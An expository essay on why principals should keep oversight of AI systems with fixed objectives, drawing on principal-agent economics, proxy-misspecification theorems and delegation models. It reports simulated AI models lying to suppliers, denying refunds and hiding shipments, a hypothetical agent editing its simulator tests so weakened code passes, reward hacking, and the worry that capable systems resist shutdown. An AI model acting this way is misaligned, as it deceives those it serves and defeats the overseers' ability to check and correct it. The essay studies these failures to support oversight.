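# The decision-theoretic case for human oversight of AI systems with fixed objectives

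## The question and the argument in outline

Human oversight of an AI system means keeping the ability to observe what the system does and to stop or correct it. Decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when she is unsure of the outcome, provides a way to analyze what that ability is worth and when it makes sense to hand a task to a machine. The analysis is hard because people seldom manage to write down everything they want from a task. Economists have long studied a human version of this difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (an employer, say) gives authority to an agent whose actions may not serve her interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an AI system with a poorly or incompletely defined objective as a case of the same problem. Unlike an employee, however, a machine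 has no interests of its own, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, so in the simplest models the whole conflict comes from the goal that people gave it.

### A vending machine and its bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, built a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500, looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and answers complaints. Under its instructions, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reproduces, the model works for a firm that will offer no further help, and it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends.

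Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 finished with an average of $9,235 over six runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes some of its methods. In one run, the model was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The competitor matched the false price. The model also refused customers their refunds. In its own notes, xAI's Grok 4.7 made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its working text at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

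Vendings and Stuff is fictional, so it has no real owner whose wishes we could check. A simulation is also weak evidence about a live business, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautioned about similar conduct by an earlier model. But suppose a real owner had given those instructions and cares whether her suppliers hear the truth and her customers get their money back. She is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf a system acts and who decides whether to delegate. The *system* is the AI that receives the task (many papers call it the robot or the agent), and *delegation* means letting it choose instead of choosing oneself. Her *true utility* measures numerically how good outcomes are by her own values, so it counts both profit and honest dealing. The *proxy objective* is the goal she gave the system, in this case the bank balance. Any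 difference between the two is a *specification error*.

Much of the argument depends on the idea of a *fixed objective*, a goal that the system treats as settled, so that nothing people later say or do counts as evidence about what it should aim at. A system whose fixed objective is to increase a bank balance can use a customer's angry email to predict sales, but not to reconsider whether increasing the balance is the right goal.

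### Expected utility, and why skill does not help

The owner can decide whether to delegate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. According to Russell, this method goes back to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for the theory in 1944.

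Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the owner score running the machine herself at 0, a profitable and honest year under the system at +10, and a year of cheated suppliers and refused refunds at −50. If she puts the chance of the bad year at 10%, the expected utility of delegating is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = +4.

That is more than 0, so she should delegate, even though a bad year loses five times as much as a good year gains. She should stop delegating once the chance of a bad year passes one in six, the point where the expected loss equals the expected gain.

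The proxy objective ranks the same two years differently. Suppose cheating earns slightly more money, so that the bank balance scores the honest year at 10 and the dishonest year at 12. A system that chooses by the balance will cheat whenever it can find a way to do so successfully. If the 10% is the chance that a middling system finds a way, then replacing that system with one that always finds a way raises the average proxy score from 10.2 to 12 but lowers the owner's expected utility from +4 to −50. If she watches only the bank balance, she will think the new system is better.

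A more capable system malfunctions less, but if its objective is misspecified, it applies the extra capability to the wrong goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would do little harm, since it would struggle to get any code change accepted. Real cases are mostly milder. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent that researchers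 had trained to maximise its score went in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

The vending results also show that a specification error can be harmless. The instructions left out honesty for every model, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. An omission hurts the principal only when the system settles on a plan that is bad by her true utility, and in Astra's runs the plan was not bad as far as honesty goes. Also, a language model that follows written instructions is not literally a maximiser of whatever they name. Marklund and colleagues concede this for systems that developers train and then deploy unchanged, and they leave to future work whether such systems behave *as if* they were maximising something. The formal models are idealised, and their results apply to a real system only to the extent that it resembles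 the ideal.

### Turing, Wiener and Russell

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and added that the species would feel humbled even so. In another radio talk from about that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he thought it probable that such machines would soon outstrip human powers and would at some stage take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener tied the danger to the machine's goal. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until its owner is bankrupt, with bottles he cannot sell, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot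 interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell turned these warnings into a criticism of the whole field. He uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics all work in much the same way. Russell thinks the mistake was to apply a definition of intelligence that suits humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, to machines, which ought to pursue ours.

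### Three questions and five premises

Discussions of this worry often conflate three questions: whether the principal should delegate at all, whether she should keep the power to correct the system (to stop it, reverse its choice or change its objective), and whether the system will let her use that power. She settles the first two by her own utility. The third is a prediction about how the system will behave, and her wishes do not affect the answer unless somebody built the system so that they would. An off switch can therefore be well worth having but fail when she tries to use it, or work perfectly but not be worth the trouble if the task is small and the likely mistakes are minor.

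The case for oversight answers all three, and it needs five premises.

1. The objective will probably omit something the principal values.
2. Strong pursuit of that objective can leave her worse off than not delegating.
3. Delegation may still be worth wanting, but she cannot tell beforehand which cases will go wrong.
4. The power to correct is worth more than it costs.
5. The system will leave that power intact.

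Premise 1 includes the word "probably" because a complete objective can be written down in some closed settings. In chess, for example, the rules define winning, and the objective fits on one line. Outside such settings, specifying a person's preferences in full is impractical and perhaps impossible, according to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, partly because some of what people value is very hard to measure. This makes omissions somewhat predictable. A recommendation system's objective includes clicks, for example, but tends to leave out the well-being of the community that uses it.

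Premise 2 claims only that pursuit of the objective *can* leave the principal worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger claim that, in a world of limited resources and under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar result by a different argument, for objectives that score outcomes and agents capable enough to reach extreme ones. However, most recorded failures have been harmless, and a designer who has seen a failure can usually patch the objective to exclude it. Marklund and colleagues accept both points but reply that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, so a patch always comes after the failure, which is tolerable when a boat goes in circles but much less so when the failure is a blackout.

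The owner has a reason to delegate whenever her sum is positive, as it was at +4. If she also knew which systems and tasks would go wrong, she could delegate the rest with little need to watch. Under Premise 3, she lacks that knowledge, and the vending runs support the premise. OpenAI's earlier models had been Andon Labs' standing example of good scores without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Anthropic's models improved on collusion. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against competitors, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers. An owner who judged either model by its predecessor would have been wrong. Andon Labs discovered these changes through testing, which can reduce the owner's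 uncertainty but not remove it.

Oversight takes the principal's time, slows the system down, and sometimes leads her to stop a good plan. Premise 4 is that the disasters she prevents outweigh these drawbacks, which can be true only if she learns of the trouble in time. Wiener compared the lack of timely information to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owner of the bottle factory could have halted production on any day, but he found out six months late that he should have.

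Premise 5 conflicts most with the other premises. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to secure that objective in advance, including by gathering resources and defending itself against interference. If he is right, the settled goal and skill that make correction valuable also give the system a reason to prevent it. The argument would then be weakest when the principal needs it most. The vending simulation provides no evidence on this point, because Vendings and Stuff never tries to correct anything.

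### Four possible conclusions

What the principal should do depends on how many of the premises are true. If the first two are true and she has no workable means of correction, she may have to decide not to delegate. In the worked example, not delegating is right whenever the chance of a bad year exceeds one in six, although she then gives up the +10 in the years that would have gone well.

She might instead delegate within limits, restricting what the system can do or how hard it pursues its objective. Marklund and colleagues give this option some mathematical support. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: even when the principal can convey only a little about what she wants, under a mild condition there is some proxy objective and level of restraint with which the system does better than a useless but harmless agent that knows nothing. She would still have to find the right level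 of restraint.

Of the argument's conclusions, only delegation under oversight, in which a person lets the system work, watches it, and steps in when it goes wrong, needs all five premises. Anyone who doubts premise 5 but wants this conclusion has to design the system so that the premise holds. Research on *corrigibility* aims to do this. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and not to prevent, provoke or manipulate it.

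The remaining possibility is to build a system that does not treat its objective as fixed. Russell proposes three principles for such a system: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the off-switch game, a small formal model, this kind of uncertainty gives the system a reason to let a human switch it off.

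Russell notes that uncertainty alone is not enough for this. Suppose a customer demands a refund without proof of purchase. The system assigns a 10% chance that the owner cares about goodwill, in which case paying is worth +10 to her, and a 90% chance that she does not, in which case paying is worth −2. The average is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the system refuses. If nothing the owner does can shift those odds, it will keep refusing, just like a system whose fixed objective scores such refunds at −0.8. It will act differently only if it treats her behaviour as evidence of what she wants. Suppose she hears of a refusal and writes in, annoyed, and the system raises the chance that she cares to 60%. Paying is now worth 6 − 0.8 = +5.2, so the system refunds the next such customer. This requires that the owner has preferences to infer and that the system infers them correctly. Russell lists among the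 unsolved problems that people's preferences change, and that a system might have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

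## What an incomplete objective costs

Premise 1 is that the objective will probably omit something the principal values. Economists came to a similar view of contracts decades ago. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each side owes the other in every possible situation, and it would align an employee's incentives perfectly with the employer's goals. In practice, hardly anyone can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract looks complete, but the buyer did not mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller did not mean to deliver after a hurricane had wiped out the crop.

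People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot imagine every situation, because thinking through a rare case takes more effort than it is worth, or because no court could verify the missing term. Similarly, AI designers overlook situations, run short of engineering time, and want some things that no known method can teach a system to recognise. Parties to a contract may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. A designer can likewise plan to revise an objective later, but this works only if the system lets her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

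A gap in a contract also distorts the work that the contract does cover. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will teach to the test, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics per repair encourages them to find faults that the cars do not have. In the AI version, a designer thinks of fetching coffee as one task, but it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anybody in the break room.

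Employment contracts are incomplete too, but courts, customs and conscience supply terms they leave out. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then somebody puts a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, even though her contract does not mention vases, because her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and because she would feel ashamed. The robot has no such implied terms unless somebody builds a way to supply them. A simple rule against breaking things would not be enough, because the vase's importance depends on the situation. It would not matter if the boxes held urgent supplies for trauma patients, unless those patients believed that breaking this particular vase would anger the gods.

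Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can work out what a community would condemn in a given context. Language models have become much better at this since 2018 because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, which may be why Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying. But Claude Opus 5.5 surely also had the information that suppliers object to lies. A system has to recognise the implied terms and also give them some weight, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the weighting as a separate thing to build.

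### A model of omitted attributes

Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe outside closed settings like chess. Premise 2, that strong pursuit of the objective can leave the principal worse off than not delegating, depends on what happens to the things she left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model of this. In it, the principal values L attributes of the world, and her true utility rises whenever any of them rises. The proxy objective includes only J < L of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The system starts from the current state of the world and changes it step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model makes no assumption about which algorithm the system uses.

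They prove in Theorem 1 that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits has fallen to its floor. As long as one of these attributes is above its floor, the system can lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This increases the proxy, so the system has not yet settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Let every floor be 0, and suppose the recommender starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with the attributes in the order just given. The system could then take this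 path:

| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, because the system uses spare capacity and evens out a lopsided start. After (5, 5, 5, 5), it can raise the proxy only by taking from diversity and well-being, and the exchange gets steadily worse for the designers. At (7, 7, 1, 1), cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees enough of the budget to lift revenue from 7 to about 7.07, which raises the proxy by 0.07 but leaves the designers a net 0.93 worse off. Over the whole path, the proxy rises from 4 to 14.1, while the designers' utility falls by 1.9.

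So premise 2 is true here, though the loss is mild and depends on the starting point and how many attributes the designers name. If they name just one, full optimisation leaves them with a utility of 10. Two attributes give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. With three, they do better than the 16 they started with, even though the proxy is incomplete and fully optimised. A recommender that began at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, would gain a lot from the same two-attribute proxy that did harm above.

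### How low utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome is much worse. For a given level of utility, however low, a state is acceptable if it is feasible and worth at least that much to the principal. The condition is that the acceptable states form a *compact* set at every level. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility down to the given level or lower, provided an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. When the condition does not hold, the system can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

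The proof builds on the step in Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some acceptable state has the highest proxy score of all acceptable states. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state and spending the freed resource on a mentioned one produces a state with a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. A system that fully maximizes the proxy must eventually pass the highest acceptable score, and from then on it can only be in unacceptable states. The floor has to be deep so that there is room to lower the unmentioned attribute.

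How low the floors must be depends on the level of utility the principal chose, and this limits what "arbitrarily bad" means. In any single world with fixed floors, her utility cannot drop below its value with every attribute at its floor. The theorem concerns a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. In the recommender example, utility cannot go below 0, and lowering the floors would not make the outcome any worse. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the system would stop at 0 with lower floors too. Even without floors, no state whose squares add up to 100 or less has a utility below −20.

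A small change to the example shows what deep floors do. Keep only revenue *r* and well-being *w*, measure both from today's level, and let *r* + *w* be at most 0, so that each unit of revenue costs a unit of well-being. Let true utility be

U = (1 − e^(−r)) + (1 − e^(−w)),

which means that each additional unit of something is worth less than the one before, and each lost unit hurts more. The proxy is revenue alone. If well-being can fall only to −1, the principal ends at about −1.1. With a floor of −5 she ends at −146, and with a floor of −10 at about −22,000. Revenue can never contribute more than 1 to offset this.

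Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives sufficient conditions for compactness. The main one concerns sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute, which must never increase as the attribute grows and must shrink towards zero. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed for another unit of an attribute must not shrink towards zero. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the compactness condition is plausible for much of what people value. The assumption of deep floors is more doubtful. The owner of a limited company that runs vending machines can lose the company and not much else, although her customers could lose more. A country could lose far more if its electricity grid were run for the wrong goal.

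### When omissions do little harm

Some values do not trade off as the theorem requires. Suppose an owner cares about the total in two bank accounts but names only one in the objective. The system moves all the money into that account and overdraws the other as far as the bank allows, but her total stays the same. Compactness fails here because the system can keep shifting money indefinitely without reaching a state that is impossible or worse for her.

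The harm also disappears if the system leaves the unmentioned attributes alone. With diversity and well-being held at 6 each, the recommender could raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.7 each, for a utility of 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction every gain in the proxy, suitably defined, is a gain in true utility. They admit that it is hard to keep a system from affecting many things that nobody has listed. They also prove that a principal who can revise the proxy along the way can do well under certain conditions, but this approach requires a working means of correction.

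Limiting optimisation also helps, as a fixed salary does for teachers. In the table, a system that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would leave the designers with the full 20. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising past that point.

### How close a proxy has to be

A principal might instead try to make the proxy accurate enough that she can let the system pursue it without restraint. This works if the proxy is accurate everywhere. If it never differs from true utility by more than ε, the state it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse for her than the best possible state. Larger errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is too high by the same constant for every output. This proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no damage.

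An objective can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these is a crash. The system's objective matches the first three values but scores the crash at 1.0, so the system will choose the crash. For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however rarely it departs from human values by more than a set tolerance. They construct one by adding a thin spike of value at the worst possible state. A developer who tests the objective on a sample of states would probably miss the spike, but a strong optimiser would steer towards it.

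Cross and colleagues also discuss an objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model from the philosopher Sven Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when it is harmful to maximise simplified measures, such as test scores in place of education. As they report it, the objection is that the model considers only proxies that leave attributes out, while a proxy might include every attribute and still weigh them wrongly. In their example, a restaurant's system values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that when the set of possible states is bounded, for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that values every attribute will lead the system there. The outcome can therefore be as bad as the worst such state, which in the recommender is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility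 of 10.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown that such proxies are likely. The recommender example suggests that a moderate error in the weights is tolerable. If the proxy is a weighted sum of all four attributes and gives revenue and engagement quality seven times their proper weight relative to the others, the system ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is 16, the same as at the start. Any smaller error of that kind leaves the designers better off than they were at the start. Including an attribute in the proxy, even with far too little weight, is much safer than leaving it out.

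But sometimes a small error in the objective is enough to keep an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy objective gives a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward. It can get a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate state, where it receives a twentieth of the large reward at every step, so it never goes on to the goal.

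Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum number of bits that the principal would have to communicate to rule such failures out when the agent is highly capable. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes needed as fallbacks, since most outcomes she could name will turn out to be unattainable. Suppose she wants an average utility of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01 after an allowance for variance, and a capable agent could bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The minimum is then 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much larger quantities in mind. In their coding example, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the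 list of fallbacks might run to millions or billions. Their proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about a similar one. They extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes but keep the clusters independent of one another. Human values are more regular than that, and a system that learned the regularities should need less information. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that a short list of goals will be safe, but weaker reason to think that no feasible amount of information would be enough.

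### Pushing on a proxy in practice

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. Recent theory makes this more precise by treating the gap between proxy and goal as random error and keeping only options with ever higher proxy scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the harmless case as one where the proxy remains informative and the goal rises to its maximum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome worsens as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme merit. Error then accounts for a growing share of the top scores, so further optimisation first becomes useless and then does harm.

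In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models. They optimised outputs against a learned *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a response, and judged the results with a separate reference model. Quality rose at first and then declined.

A newer experiment found the same pattern in a method that developers now use widely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of checklist items that a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate questions and had the answers graded by both the cheap judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Both scores improved until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It averaged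 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Dropping a random half of the checklist items from the reward at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

The stronger judge is only a proxy for what patients or scientists want. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but concede that errors that change with the model could. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to trust judges of this class. It compared three frontier models individually with human graders in medicine and science, and found that they agreed with the human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. A more serious limitation for premise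 2 is that a score can fall from its peak without falling below its starting point. The experiment is good evidence that too much optimisation wastes earlier gains, but it does not establish that the principal would have been better off without any training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a principal can safely push. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for her true preferences and supplied up to 300,000 judgements about which of two responses was better. They trained much smaller reward models on these judgements, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 candidate responses, and scored the picks with the large model. According to their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

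√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behavior. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. In the experiments, the best gain at each M followed the square root of log M closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest model without noise in the judgements), although a plain logarithm fitted that model nearly as well.

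By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling on safe optimisation by only about 40%. The proofs use the expected true reward given the data as the proxy, and with such a proxy, more optimisation eventually stops helping but never lowers expected true reward. The decline comes from proxies that overrate some responses in ways the data do not justify, as trained reward models do. For those proxies, the formula describes how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the data, but it does not locate the peak for a particular task. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by scoring the candidates with the 70-billion-parameter model, but a real principal has no such model of her own preferences.

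## When delegating to a system with different values is rational

Premise 3 is that delegating to an agent with an imperfect objective may still be worthwhile, but that the principal cannot tell beforehand which cases will go wrong. Economists have studied the first claim for about fifty years, mostly with managers and officials in mind. In the model that Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977, a principal delegates decisions to an agent who knows more than she does but has biased preferences. As Ball and Gao (2023) describe in *Benefiting from Bias*, she can use the agent's knowledge only by giving him discretion, which he can use to tilt decisions in his own favor.

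A principal can also delegate without meaning to. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever a better-informed subordinate puts in front of her keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. So does an owner who approves every order an AI system proposes because she cannot check them.

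### A system that orders too much

Suppose the owner of a vending business orders stock once a week. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 truckload, and her loss is the square of the difference between the order and θ. If she orders without knowing θ, her best choice is half a truckload, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The system can predict θ exactly, but its objective counts sales and leaves out waste, so it always orders θ + b, and her loss is b² every week. She should delegate if b² is less than 1/12, that is, if b is below about 0.289. A system that orders a quarter of a truckload too much every week is still worth using, because it predicts demand accurately enough to keep her loss to 0.0625.

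She can do better by limiting the order. At b = 0.2, full delegation costs 0.040. Suppose she forbids orders above 0.8. While θ is below 0.6, the system orders 0.2 too much, as before. When θ is higher, it orders 0.8, which is right on average, and the average squared error is 0.0133. Her expected loss is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029.

Under Ball and Gao's general rule for an informed agent, the best cap is the decision the principal would make herself if she knew only that the state was high enough for the cap to bind. In this example the best cap is 1 − b, and the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, which stays below 1/12 until b reaches 0.5. A cap therefore raises the largest tolerable bias from 0.289 to 0.5, although near 0.5 the system has hardly any discretion.

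Holmström proved that in this setting the principal does best by permitting a single unbroken range of decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that this also holds in more general settings if the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. They assume that the principal can only choose which decisions to permit and cannot pay the agent according to results, which suits an AI system because it earns no wages.

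The owner might prefer to ask the system for a forecast and place the order herself. But a system that aims at larger orders has a reason to exaggerate, so she has a reason to discount its forecasts. In the standard model of such communication (Crawford and Sobel 1982), a system with b = 0.2 can credibly convey at most whether θ is above or below 0.1. She then orders either 0.55 or 0.05, for an expected loss of 0.061, which is worse than the 0.040 from letting the system choose the order freely. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually lowers her expected utility unless the conflict is extreme, which challenges Premise 4.

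A smaller bias is usually better for the principal, but Ball and Gao describe an exception. In their model, the agent has to make an effort to learn the state. The principal can motivate him by forbidding the decision he would make if he learned nothing. Forbidding it hurts her less if it differs slightly from the decision she would make in ignorance. She therefore sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, depending on how much effort learning takes. This matters for an AI system only if its objective discourages checking, as it might if the system earned reward for finishing quickly.

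### When the bias is unknown

All these results assume that the principal knows b, but the owner of a new AI system seldom does. Suppose she thinks that b is 0.05 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Delegating is unsafe even though the average bias, 0.145, is well under the threshold of 0.289. Her loss depends on the square of the bias, so the rare bad system accounts for most of her expected loss.

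| Rule | Cost if b = 0.05 | Cost if b = 1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She orders half a truckload herself | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The system orders freely | 0.0025 | 1.000 | 0.102 |
| The system may not order above 1 | 0.0024 | 0.333 | 0.036 |
| The system may not order above 0.76 | 0.0064 | 0.151 | 0.021 |

Forbidding orders above 1 makes delegation worthwhile. She never needs more than one truckload, so this cap does no harm if the system is good, and it cuts the damage from a bad system by two thirds. The best cap is about 0.76, which blocks some orders that would have been right but halves the remaining damage from the bad system. If she could find out beforehand which system she had, she would delegate only to the one with the small bias, and her expected loss would fall to about 0.010, roughly half of what it is under the best cap.

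Both caps work only if the principal knows where the danger lies and the system is unable to exceed the cap, or at least does not try. The example makes both conditions easy to meet. The owner knows that the danger lies in large orders, but a principal who has left something out of the objective may not know where it lies.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a principal who knows even less. She decides which patients get a risky treatment, using an AI system that may be trying to help or hurt her. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from her records that 40% of patients need the treatment. Without further information, she treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0.

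She now lets the system use an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it, the system reports this, and she gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile system in the same situation could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches her records. She would then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, she should use the system only if she thought it more than 60% likely to be on her side.

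This supports the second half of Premise 3, because a check against everything the principal already knows does not expose the hostile system. Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the share of cases that the system can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out only 1% of them, the system can cause at most 1% of patients to get a treatment they do not need. The same limit reduces the benefit from a friendly system. When less than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, benefit and harm shrink at the same rate, so a principal who weighs only the best case against the worst should give the system either full information or none. A limit in between makes sense if she has to keep the worst case above some minimum, or if the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half, where the tradeoff is more complicated. In the stock example,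 the cap of one truckload worked better because it removed only orders that were never right.

The worst case in *Friend or Foe* is a system that knows the truth and uses it to do as much harm as possible. Specification errors are usually milder, so these figures show how bad delegation could be under a given limit. To decide whether to delegate, a principal also needs some estimate of how likely the bad cases are.

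### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a system is aligned enough to delegate to, given that the principal is unsure of its values and abilities. It divides the question into *accuracy* (how good the system's beliefs are), *alignment* (how close its values are to the principal's), and *reach* (which options and problems it has access to). In the stock example, the system had perfect accuracy and the same reach as the owner, and its alignment depended on b.

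They start with a system that shares the principal's values and reach, so that only its beliefs differ from hers. She *totally trusts* it if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E_π is her expectation and E(X) is the system's. Theorem 3.2, which Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, states that she will be willing to delegate every possible decision to the system if and only if she totally trusts it.

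Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a world that has two possible states, *a* and *b*. The principal thinks they are equally likely. The system is 80% confident of *a* when *a* is true and 90% confident of *b* when *b* is true. The principal must bet on one state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she bets herself, her expected payoff is 0. If she delegates, the system always bets on the true state, so she is certain to win 1.

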